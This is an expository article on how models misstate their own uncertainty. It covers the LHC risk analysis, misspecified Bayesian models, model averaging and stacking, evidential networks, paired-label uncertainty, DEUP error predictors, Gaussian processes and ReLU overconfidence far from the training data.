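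A popular argument for safety was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Alexander describes online commenters who used it to reach probabilities of disaster as low as one in $10^{25}$. But Giddings and Mangano pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Alexander thinks nobody should have been more than 99% sure that such a simple argument was flawless. At that confidence, the argument could lower the probability of disaster by at most a factor of 100, because $(1-r)\,q$ is still a hundredth of the prior.

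A flawed safety analysis of an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, put the risk of a disaster involving an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this analysis. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the analysis as a whole would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, far larger than the estimated risk.

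After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that the Earth's survival was evidence of safety. Anyone making that argument must live on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. When they corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, a smaller upper limit than the original analysis had given.

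Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk for the LHC. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a probability of at most $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't settle the question.

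They also praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case from three arguments. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they should at least keep their electric charge, and the Earth would then already have stopped some of those made by cosmic rays. If that argument fails too, any black hole able to eat the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster requires all three arguments to fail. If each had a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million. However, all three rely on current physics, and a one in 10,000 chance of a shared mistake would matter more than the one in a million chance of three separate mistakes.

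### What to expect if the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers to estimate $P(\text{not } A)$ roughly. An analysis of the biomedical literature estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Ord and colleagues also suggested estimating the chances of a wrong theory, a wrong model and a wrong calculation separately. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.

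$P(X \mid \text{not } A)$ is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is for the LHC. Yet the answer depends largely on it. The table uses the earlier example, in which the model's estimate is one in a billion and the chance that the model is flawed is one in a thousand.

| Chance of disaster if the model is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Multiple of the reported figure |
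|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ord and colleagues use the second row for their own illustration. I would not draw strong conclusions from any particular row, because nobody measured the values in the first column.

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised a similar move in debates about the far future. Some people argue that a claim about humanity's long-term prospects matters enormously even if it has only a 1% chance of being true. Thorstad replies that 1% is a high probability for a strong claim without much evidence. There are countless such claims, and most contradict one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. Anyone who gives one of them a 1% chance should argue for that number.

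This objection also applies to the 1% in the worked example. "The argument is flawed" covers everything from a misplaced decimal point to a mistaken theory of gravity, and most flaws would leave the Earth safe. The flaw in the cosmic ray argument for the New York collider was one of these harmless ones. But a tiny value for $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$ also needs support, and leaving out the second term amounts to setting it to zero.

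Even without an estimate of $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the formula limits the overall probability in the example to between about one in a billion and one in a thousand. This range shows that the model alone doesn't justify a confidence of one in a billion, but it doesn't show that the risk is ten thousand times higher.

When a model makes many predictions, its track record can replace some of the guesswork about how reliable it is. A hospital can count how often a classifier is wrong when its confidence is above 99.9%. But even if the classifier made no errors, the hospital would need about three billion independent cases to show, at the usual 95% level, that the error rate is below one in a billion. Likewise, we can't tell from the LHC's years of safe operation whether the risk was one in a billion or one in 100,000.

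### More data and a wrong line

In statistics, a flaw in the model is usually close to certain. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) states that the assumptions behind a Bayesian analysis almost never hold exactly. This raises the question of how such flaws affect the model's stated uncertainty.

In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2026) fitted a straight line to 15, 50 and then 250 data points from a sine curve with random noise. The 95% *credible interval*, the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, narrowed each time, but around the wrong line.

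A calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and $\pi$, where the sine curve rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The learner knows that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the example from White and colleagues. The best straight line is flat, at a height of $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. The true height at the middle of the range is 1. With a flat prior, the typical credible interval for that height is as follows:

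| Data points | Typical 95% credible interval | True height |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.43 to 0.84 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.53 to 0.75 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.59 to 0.69 | 1 |

Predictions of single outcomes are also overconfident. With unlimited data, the model's 95% prediction interval runs from $-0.15$ to 1.42 everywhere, but it contains about 85% of outcomes at the middle of the range and only 64% at either end. If the learner estimates the noise, it treats the misfit as extra noise and widens the interval, but coverage at the ends is still only 81%.

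The general theory explains both the wrong centre and the wrong width. If the model is correct, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem says that, under standard conditions and with enough data, a 95% credible interval is also a confidence interval, so it would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. If the model is wrong, the posterior still narrows, but around the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews the conditions for this.

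The width can be wrong even when the centre is right. For a single parameter and $n$ data points, the two variances are approximately

$$\text{posterior variance} = \frac{1}{nV}, \qquad \text{actual variance of the estimate} = \frac{J}{nV^2}.$$

$V$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, on average per data point, and $J$ measures how much its slope varies from sample to sample. If the model is correct, $J = V$ and the two variances agree, but they generally differ if the model is wrong.

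For example, suppose a software error stores four copies of each of 400 patients' blood pressure readings, and the model treats the 1,600 records as independent. Then $J = 4V$, so the interval is half as wide as it should be. It is centred on the true mean on average, but a 95% interval contains that mean only 67% of the time. Intervals can also be too wide. If the model assumes twice as much noise as there is, a 95% interval contains the true mean more than 99.9% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) concludes that credible sets from a wrong model can be either overconfident or too cautious.

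Jewson reviews several repairs. A common one raises the likelihood to a power $w$ below 1, so that the data count for less. For the copied records, $w = 1/4$ is exactly right. For models with several parameters, a single $w$ generally can't correct every width, so other methods adjust the posterior to match the actual variance. The model is still a straight line after any of these repairs. With $w = 1/4$, 250 data points count as about 62, and the interval still narrows around the wrong height as more data arrive.

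### Averaging over a list of models

*Bayesian model averaging* applies the Bayesian average described earlier to a list of separate models, weighting each by its posterior probability. Suppose a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and both are equally likely. After one head, the 60% model has a posterior probability of 0.6. Picking the more probable model would give the next toss a 60% chance of heads. The average gives $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$, and over many such coins, a second head follows the first 52% of the time. Averaging therefore fixes the overconfidence that comes from choosing one listed model and ignoring the other.

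This depends on the true model being on the list. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, considered what happens if the coin is actually fair. The two models are then equally wrong, but with many tosses the posterior usually favours one of them strongly. The odds in favour of the 60% model are $1.5^{h-t}$ after $h$ heads and $t$ tails, so it gets a probability of 99.2% after 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, and the 40% model gets the same probability after 494 heads. Yang and Zhu calculated that with 1,000 tosses, only 27% of datasets leave both models with a probability above 1%. With a million tosses, fewer than 1% do.

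The better model may also need many tosses to become the more probable one. If the list contains 42% and 60%, the 42% model is closer to a fair coin and will eventually be favored, but after 1,000 tosses the 60% model still has a probability above 99% in about 15% of datasets. Yang and Zhu suspect that this explains a problem in evolutionary biology, where Bayesian methods often give a family tree of species a probability close to 100%, even when different models of evolution lead to conflicting trees.

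*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in economics. A well-known study had compared nine versions of a model of the US economy, and one version had a posterior probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues recalculated the probabilities on 1,000 bootstrap samples of the data. In 35% of the samples, one version had a probability above 99%, but it was not the same version each time, and five different versions exceeded 99% in at least one sample.

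The weights also depend on details that hardly affect the predictions. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a parameter that probably lies between $-1$ and 1. Priors with standard deviations of 10 and 1,000 are both almost flat over that range. Switching from 10 to 1,000 barely changes the model's predictions, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 100.

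Yao and colleagues instead recommend *stacking*, which chooses the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate on data points left out of the fitting. For the fair coin with 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, stacking gives the 60% model a weight of 0.53, and the combined probability of heads is 50.6%, compared with 59.8% under Bayesian model averaging. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes stacking for a system in which a language model writes the candidate models, because there is no reason to expect any of them to be true.

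*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites the view that model averaging tends to predict better than a single selected model, even when every model on the list is wrong. This comparison is fair because most people who don't average pick one model and ignore the rest. But averaging and stacking can only combine the models on the list. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, no weighting of the 40% and 60% models gives heads a probability above 60%.

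In the formula from Ord and colleagues, $A$ now means "one of the listed models is true", and Bayesian model averaging sets $P(\text{not } A)$ to zero. Someone could reserve 5% for "none of these", but updating that 5% with Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data if no listed model were true, and calculating that probability would take another model.

People can still check whether the listed models fit the data at all. White and colleagues mention intervals that miss too many outcomes and errors that fall mostly in one direction as warning signs. For the fair coin, counting heads is enough. The 60% model predicts about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 15, so the observed 506 is six standard deviations too low. The posterior still gives this model 99.2% because the only other model on the list fits even worse.

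## Why an uncertainty estimator that sees only the input fails

Averaging over many large neural networks takes a lot of compute. One alternative that takes less is to train a single network that outputs, from the input $x$ alone, both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Another is to train a second model to predict from $x$ how large the first model's error will be. Both have the same problem, because a model's lack of knowledge depends on its training set $D$, which isn't part of $x$.

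### Networks that output a distribution over probabilities

An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each outcome. An *evidential network*, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, outputs a distribution over those probabilities, as do the *prior networks* that Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales introduced the same year. With two outcomes, an evidential network outputs two positive numbers $a$ and $b$, which define a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution like the ones in the coin example. The prediction is the mean, $a/(a+b)$, and the sum $a+b$ is supposed to reflect the amount of evidence. Ideally, the network would output Beta(1,1) for an unfamiliar input and Beta(501,501) for one it has good reason to treat as 50–50.

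The coin learner got $a$ and $b$ by counting tosses. A network has to learn suitable values from its training data, which contain only outcomes, such as "heads" or "stroke". Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether a network can learn these values from outcomes alone.

A network can learn probabilities from outcomes. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a network trained to minimise the Brier score does best in the long run by predicting 70%. A loss with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. But there is no true amount of ignorance for a network to match. The coin has one bias, and two learners who have seen different numbers of tosses should report different spreads around it. Learning a distribution of biases from data would require a sample of biases, and Bengs and colleagues point out that such a sample can't exist because the bias is a constant.

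The loss in many of these networks is an average. Let $Q$ be the distribution that the network outputs, with mean $\bar\theta$, and let $y$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Averaging the squared error over $Q$ gives

$$L_2(Q, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\,(\theta - y)^2 = (\bar\theta - y)^2 + \text{Var}_Q(\theta).$$

The variance adds to the loss whatever the outcome is, so the learner is always penalized for expressing uncertainty. After two heads in two tosses, a learner that started from the uniform prior has the posterior Beta(3,1), and its average loss on those tosses is 0.1. Keeping the same 75% prediction but removing the variance would reduce the loss to 0.0625. Complete certainty that the coin always lands heads would reduce it to zero.

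In general, the loss is lowest when $Q$ puts all its weight on the observed frequency of heads, no matter how many times the coin is tossed. Bengs and colleagues prove this for distributions of any shape and for a class of losses that includes the Brier score and the log loss.

### Penalising certainty

Evidential networks usually correct for this with a second term in the training loss, $\lambda\, d_{KL}(Q, Q_0)$, which penalises the network for moving away from the uniform distribution $Q_0$. The developer chooses the weight $\lambda$.

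For the coin, the general solution that Bengs and colleagues quote makes the effect easy to calculate. With the log loss and an observed frequency of heads $\hat{p}$, the best output is

$$\text{Beta}\left(1 + \frac{\hat{p}}{\lambda},\; 1 + \frac{1-\hat{p}}{\lambda}\right).$$

The number of tosses doesn't appear in this formula, because every toss adds its own copy of the penalty. However many tosses there are, the output matches a Bayesian learner's output after $1/\lambda$ tosses. The table gives the standard deviation of $\theta$ when half the tosses land heads.

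| Tosses | Bayesian learner, uniform prior | Network, $\lambda = 1$ | Network, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Network, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The same thing happens with real inputs. Suppose a training set has 10 patients of one kind and 10,000 of another, and half of each group had a stroke. A network flexible enough to treat the groups separately would minimise this loss by outputting the same distribution for both, even though the training set contains a thousand times more evidence about one of them.

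For the coin, a developer could fix this by setting $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of tosses, which gives exactly the Bayesian answer. Bengs and colleagues object that this controls the learner's uncertainty from outside. The problem is worse with real inputs, because each $x$ would need its own $\lambda$ based on how many training cases are relevant to it, which is roughly what the network was meant to estimate.

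Bengs and colleagues also ran simulations, and their results are consistent with a penalty that counts once for the whole dataset. More tosses therefore narrowed the output, but its width still depended heavily on $\lambda$. They measured the output's spread in bits, where 0 means complete certainty and about 10 means complete ignorance. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the spread was 0 bits with $\lambda = 0.00001$, 3.4 with $\lambda = 0.1$, and 6.5 with $\lambda = 10$.

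### Could a better loss work?

These results concern particular losses, but a follow-up paper by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded that no loss seems to reward honest reports of epistemic uncertainty the way proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities.

A learner with no data about a coin would honestly report Beta(1,1), while one that has seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would honestly report Beta(501,501). Both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, so under any loss function scored on that toss, they expect the same loss from any given report. If Beta(501,501) is the best report for one learner, it is also the best for the other. No loss function can therefore make the honest report the single best choice for both.

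A loss that scores only the mean of the report does not penalize an honest report, but it gives every spread the same score, so training does not favor the right one. The problem also affects regression, where the outcome is a number. Bengs and colleagues show that the loss used in *deep evidential regression*, a popular method, can score a vague report better than one that is certain of the correct distribution.

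Their explanation is that learning about one's own ignorance needs a prior, which then influences how much ignorance the learner reports.

### Two labels for each input

The argument against a better loss assumes that the learner sees one outcome at a time. With two tosses of the same coin, the learners' predictions no longer match. The learner with no data gives two heads a probability of 1/3, while the learner who knows the coin is fair gives it 1/4. Pairs of outcomes therefore carry information about epistemic uncertainty that single outcomes don't.

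Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turned this into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Each training example has an input and two independent labels, for instance from two people who looked at the same picture. The model learns to predict the first label from the input, and the second from the input and the first label.

Suppose half the coins in a drawer land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and the model can't tell them apart. The first row of this table is for a drawer of fair coins. A model trained on pairs of tosses from the mixed drawer would learn the second row.

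| Drawer | First toss heads | Both heads | Second toss heads, if the first was heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coins fair | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 50% | 41% | 82% |

For a single toss, the drawers are indistinguishable. But seeing one head raises the probability of another from 50% to 82% in the mixed drawer and doesn't change it in the fair one. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student looking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the subject. They turn the improvement into a variance:

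$$V(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\big[p(y \mid y, x) - p(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $p(y \mid y, x)$ is the probability that the second label is $y$ if the first was $y$. For heads in the mixed drawer, $V = 0.5 \times (0.82 - 0.5) = 0.16$. Its square root is 0.4, and the coins' true probabilities are indeed 40 percentage points away from the model's 50%.

Only training requires the second label. To measure uncertainty about a new coin, the user gets the model's probability of heads, then enters "heads" as if it were the result of a first toss and gets the probability again.

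Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated at predicting pairs, $V$ equals the variance of the true probabilities among the inputs that the model doesn't distinguish. The proof doesn't depend on what those probabilities look like, so it holds even when the model is too simple for its task. In one of their tests with a large training set, an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian method for fitting curves) gave low uncertainty in a region where they fitted badly, and an evidential network gave high uncertainty in a region where it fitted well. The uncertainty from the paired method matched the actual errors in both regions. On photographs that many people had labelled, the paired method also did better than the existing methods tested.

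*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to numerical outcomes, where the covariance between the two predicted measurements replaces $V$. Suppose a model can't distinguish two equally common wing positions, with average forces of 2 and 4, and each measurement has a noise variance of 1. A single measurement then has a variance of 2. Of this, 1 is noise and 1 is the variance of the two averages, which equals the covariance between two measurements at the same position.

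Most datasets have only one label per input, and copying it to make a pair doesn't help. Foglia and colleagues prove that the covariance then equals the total uncertainty, which is 2 in the example, because the model learns that the second label always repeats the first. Partly dependent labels, such as when the second annotator can see the first one's answer, should cause a milder form of this problem.

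This limits where the method is useful. Researchers can often repeat a measurement, and Foglia and colleagues tested their method on wind tunnel data. But nobody can observe the same patient's next ten years twice. Two patients with identical records would count as a repeat, because the record is the input, but detailed records rarely match exactly.

The guarantee also requires a model that is already calibrated on pairs, and a model trained on a few hundred examples may not be. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues get around this by using held-out pairs to construct intervals for the true probability that are valid even if the model is miscalibrated. These guarantees, like those for conformal prediction, hold on average over a population of inputs. So the paired method measures something narrower than evidential networks are meant to measure. It measures how much a model loses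 by treating different inputs alike, but doesn't directly measure how much the model would change with another training set.

### Predicting the error instead

An *error predictor* is a second model that predicts the loss of the first. It does have something to learn from, because anyone can calculate a model's loss once the outcome is in. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, developed a version for models that keep changing. (The name stands for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, and the group included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.)

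They measure epistemic uncertainty by *excess risk*. Let $R(f, x)$ be the expected loss of model $f$ at input $x$, and let $A(x)$ be the expected loss of the best possible predictor (not to be confused with the learning algorithm $A$). Then

$$\text{excess risk} = R(f, x) - A(x).$$

Suppose patients with a certain record stay in hospital for six days on average, with a variance of 4, and a model predicts nine days. The model's expected squared error is $4 + (9-6)^2 = 13$. The best possible predictor would still have an expected squared error of 4, so the model's excess risk is 9.

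An advantage of excess risk over the width of a Bayesian posterior is that it includes error from misspecification. For the straight line fitted to a sine curve, the credible interval at the middle of the range shrinks towards zero width as data accumulate, but the excess risk there stays at about 0.13, the squared gap between the line and the curve.

If the model never changes, building an error predictor is straightforward:

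1. Take labelled cases that the model didn't see in training.
2. Calculate the model's loss on each case.
3. Train a second model to predict this loss from $x$.
4. Subtract an estimate of $A(x)$.

Giving the error predictor only $x$ does no harm here. With $f$ fixed, $R(f, x)$ depends only on $x$, and the held-out losses are noisy observations of its value.

Step 4 is the weak point, because you can't separate the model's error from noise with only one outcome per input. Lahlou and colleagues suggest measuring the outcome repeatedly at the same input. With two measurements, half their squared difference equals the noise variance on average, so this approach also benefits from paired data. Without repeated measurements, they set $A(x)$ to zero and treat the whole predicted loss as epistemic. This overstates epistemic uncertainty, but the ranking of inputs is still useful if the noise is about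 the same everywhere.

### What happens after retraining

Lahlou and colleagues were most interested in learners that choose their own training data. For instance, a laboratory might use a model to decide which chemical compound to test next, favouring compounds for which its predictions are uncertain.

Suppose the model predicts a score of 4 for a compound and the test gives 10, a squared error of 36. The laboratory adds the result to the training set and retrains the model, which now predicts 9.8, a squared error of 0.04. An error predictor that sees only $x$ still has an error of 36 recorded for this compound. If the laboratory relies on that predictor, it may test the same compound again.

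Collecting the new error as well doesn't solve this. The error predictor would then have two records for the same $x$, one with an error of 36 and the other with 0.04, but a function of $x$ can return only one number. The predictor has to learn the loss at $x$ of the model trained on $D$, which is a function of the pair $(x, D)$. For the same reason, the input alone can't determine a prediction's confidence.

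Feeding an entire training set into the error predictor is impractical, so DEUP replaces $D$ with a few numbers that describe it near $x$. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Choose a new case $x$ and observe its outcome. Before adding it to the training set, calculate the current model's loss on it.
2. Calculate features that describe the current training set at $x$. They are the density of training cases around $x$, the variance of predictions at $x$ (from a Gaussian process or an ensemble), and whether $x$ is already in the training set. The input itself can be another feature.
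3. Store these features together with the loss, as one training example for the error predictor.
4. Add the new case to $D$. Retrain the model, update the density and variance estimates, and retrain the error predictor.

The old record now does no harm, because it links the error of 36 to having few training cases nearby and a high variance. After retraining, the same compound has a higher density of training cases around it and a lower variance, so the error predictor can assign it a small error without unlearning the old record.

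At the start there are no such records, and collecting them is expensive if every outcome requires an experiment. Lahlou and colleagues therefore create some from the initial data by cross-validation. They split the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and record its losses and features on the part left out. They repeat this with new splits until there are enough records. Losses on the cases a model was trained on would be too small to use instead.

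### Testing DEUP on images

In their main image experiment, Lahlou and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They then showed it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. None of the ten labels is right for a house number, so the loss increases with the probability the classifier gives to any of them.

The error predictor's training data included no house numbers. To give the predictor examples of unfamiliar images, the researchers trained classifiers on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recorded their losses on the other two. They did this five times, then trained the final classifier on all ten classes.

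In the table, the rank correlation measures how well a method's uncertainty orders the house-number images by the classifier's actual loss, with 1 for a perfect ordering. The detection score is the chance that a random house-number image gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image. DUQ and DUE estimate uncertainty with a single network, and MC dropout randomly switches off parts of a network to get varied predictions.

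| Method | Rank correlation with loss | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |
| Deep ensemble (5 networks) | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DUE | 0.378 | 0.929 |
| DUQ | 0.376 | 0.927 |
| MC dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |

DEUP was no better than a deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, but it was somewhat better at predicting how badly the classifier would do on them. With a larger classifier, its rank correlation was 0.465, against 0.401 for the ensemble. The gain is modest, and a correlation of this size still leaves many images in the wrong order. DEUP also isn't a complete alternative to the other methods here, because it used DUE's variance as one of its features.

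The researchers then varied what the error predictor could see.

| Features given to the error predictor | Rank correlation, smaller classifier | Rank correlation, larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.352 | 0.376 |
| Image, density and variance | 0.382 | 0.397 |
| Variance and membership | 0.401 | 0.419 |
| Density and membership | 0.403 | 0.421 |
| Density and variance | 0.419 | 0.447 |
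| Density, variance and membership | 0.426 | 0.465 |

Predicting error from the image alone gave the worst result, below what DUE's variance achieves without any error predictor. This is probably because of how the researchers made the training records. A photograph of a dog was unfamiliar to a classifier trained without dogs, but familiar to the others and to the final one. The right error for a dog photograph therefore depended on the classifier, and density and variance contain information about the classifier that the photograph lacks.

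Adding the image to density and variance made the predictions worse, probably because the error predictor overfitted to it. Lahlou and colleagues saw similar overfitting when they used DEUP to search for the maximum of a function with many dimensions. In a one-dimensional search, including the input $x$ helped, but $x$ alone again wasn't enough. A developer therefore has to test which features work for each task.

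### Where DEUP falls short

A better ranking doesn't mean the size of the uncertainty is right. Lahlou and colleagues also predicted how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. DEUP's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual errors, compared with 0.30 for a deep ensemble. But its 68% intervals contained only 36% of the outcomes, compared with 11% for the ensemble's, so DEUP was much better calibrated but still badly overconfident.

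The density and variance features are a crude summary of a training set. Two training sets can have the same density and variance at $x$ and still lead to models with different errors there, for instance if one contains wrong labels. The error predictor is also a trained model, so its output depends on its own training data and assumptions. It learned from the kinds of unfamiliar input that its developers created, such as inputs from missing classes, and may do worse on other kinds.

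Training DEUP with the density and variance features takes about as much computation as training five networks, so it loses the computational savings that made single-network estimators attractive. Lahlou and colleagues list this as a problem for future work, along with estimating noise when measurements can't be repeated. They also leave open how DEUP behaves in theory when the main model is misspecified.

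### Developments since 2025

Researchers still use evidential networks, but make more modest claims for them. *Position* (2025), which argues that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, says that regularisation largely controls the uncertainty from evidential networks, so it is meaningful only in a relative sense. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models what people click on in search results, accepts this criticism and uses the method as a heuristic. It rewards spread-out distributions and stops training early, before the output can collapse to a single point. This may produce a useful ranking, but how uncertain the model appears then depends on the stopping time as well as on $\lambda$.

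Other researchers have changed how uncertainty is represented mathematically. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) derives a training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing incomplete knowledge. *probly* (2026), an overview of current methods, also describes *credal sets*, which replace the distribution over probabilities with a set of them, such as "between 40% and 70%". With a set, the learner doesn't have to specify how plausible each probability is. But a learner with 10 tosses should still report a wider range than one with 1,000, so the method needs a way to account for the amount of data.

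*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration, which groups cases for which a model outputs the same distribution and checks whether the distribution's mean matches the observed frequency. The test is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups 50% predictions together whether their spread is narrow or wide. Epistemic calibration separates them, so it can find errors that cancel out in the combined group.

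The test can't show that the spread is right. For a fair coin, a model that always outputs Beta(1,1) passes, and so does one that always outputs Beta(501,501), because both means match the frequency of heads. Hoarau proves that if a model passes the test, its spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean. The test has the same problem as a loss function because it uses single outcomes.

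An error predictor's estimate of epistemic uncertainty depends heavily on the noise estimate. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tests the fixed-model version of DEUP, using the model's average squared error as the noise level for every input. If the average is 4, an input with a predicted error of 2 gets an epistemic uncertainty of $2 - 4 = -2$, but true excess risk can't be negative because no model beats the best possible predictor. With this noise estimate, the output shows only whether an input is harder or easier than average.

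*When Alpha Breaks* (2026) adapts DEUP to a model that ranks stocks by their expected returns. It measures error as the distance between a stock's predicted and actual rank, and replaces negative uncertainties with zero. It then uses the uncertainties to limit how much money goes into each stock. A separate check determines whether to use the model at all.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) explains why the separate check is needed. An error predictor trained on data from several market conditions learns the average error across them. Suppose a model's squared error for a certain kind of stock is 1 in calm markets and 9 in a crisis, and 80% of the training data come from calm markets. The error predictor will predict 2.6 in both, which is too high in calm markets and far too low in a crisis. The relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed even though the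 main model is the same. If the stocks look the same in both conditions, DEUP's density and variance features wouldn't help, because those features describe only the input and the training set.

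## Estimators that take the training data into account

DEUP gives its error predictor a few numbers that summarise the training set near $x$. Other estimators use the training cases themselves. Some measure how far $x$ lies from them, some retrain the model on altered versions of them, and some take the whole training set as part of the input.

### The variance of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model of an unknown curve. Its main assumption is the *kernel* $k(x, x')$, which is the covariance between the curve's values at two inputs before any data arrive. A common choice is

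$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the covariance fades with distance. With this kernel, the curve's value at every input starts with a variance of 1. The training data reduce it to

$$\text{Var}(x) = k(x, x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}.$$

Here $\mathbf{k}$ lists the covariances between $x$ and each training input, $K$ contains the covariances among the training inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

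With a single training point, no noise and a length scale of 1, the variance at distance $d$ from that point is $1 - e^{-d^2}$. The variance is zero at the point, about 0.22 at distance 0.5, and almost 1 at distance 3, where the training point has almost no effect.

The formula contains the training inputs but not their labels. If the training point has the value 2, the prediction at distance 0.5 is about 1.8, and if it has the value $-1$, the prediction is about $-0.9$. The variance is 0.22 in both cases. Labels usually affect the variance indirectly, because people choose the length scale that best fits the labels. Changing the length scale from 1 to 0.25 raises the variance at distance 0.5 from 0.22 to 0.98.

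Unlike evidential networks, a Gaussian process therefore gives lower uncertainty where there are more training cases. But the amount of uncertainty is only right if the kernel is right. Suppose a curve is 0 at two training points one unit apart and rises to 1 halfway between them. With a length scale of 1, the process predicts 0 at the midpoint with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the true value is almost six standard deviations from the prediction.

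Lahlou and colleagues open their DEUP paper with an illustration of this problem. They fitted a Gaussian process to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the band of one standard deviation badly missed the true curve. After they added five more points, the standard deviation was almost zero everywhere, and they point out that it would therefore not lead a learner to explore the gap.

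### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of ordinary neural network classifiers usually approaches 100% as the input moves away from all the training data.

The proof covers networks built from ReLUs, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input. A straight line going outwards eventually enters a region and stays in it. From there on, the gap between the top two scores normally grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes and a gap equal to half the distance, the confidence is 73% at distance 2, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20. Dividing all scores by a constant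 delays this rise in confidence but doesn't prevent it.

The theorem holds only for inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It also doesn't apply to every kind of network. Hein and colleagues show that a *radial basis function* network, which adds up bumps centred on the training points, has low confidence far from the data. Every bump is close to zero there, so with ten classes, each class gets a probability of about 10%.

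One method for image classifiers adds noise images to the training data and penalises the network for any confidence about them. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, while the error rate on the original task stayed about the same. The network's confidence then depends on which images its developers chose as examples of unfamiliar ones.

Other researchers designed networks whose confidence depends on how far an input is from the training data. In 2020, Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced DUQ, in which confidence falls with the distance between an input's features (the network's internal description of it) and a learned centre for each class. Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP the same year, replacing the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Both methods also limit how much the earlier layers can shrink the distances between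 inputs, because a network trained on cats but not trucks would be as confident about a truck as about a cat if it gave them the same features.

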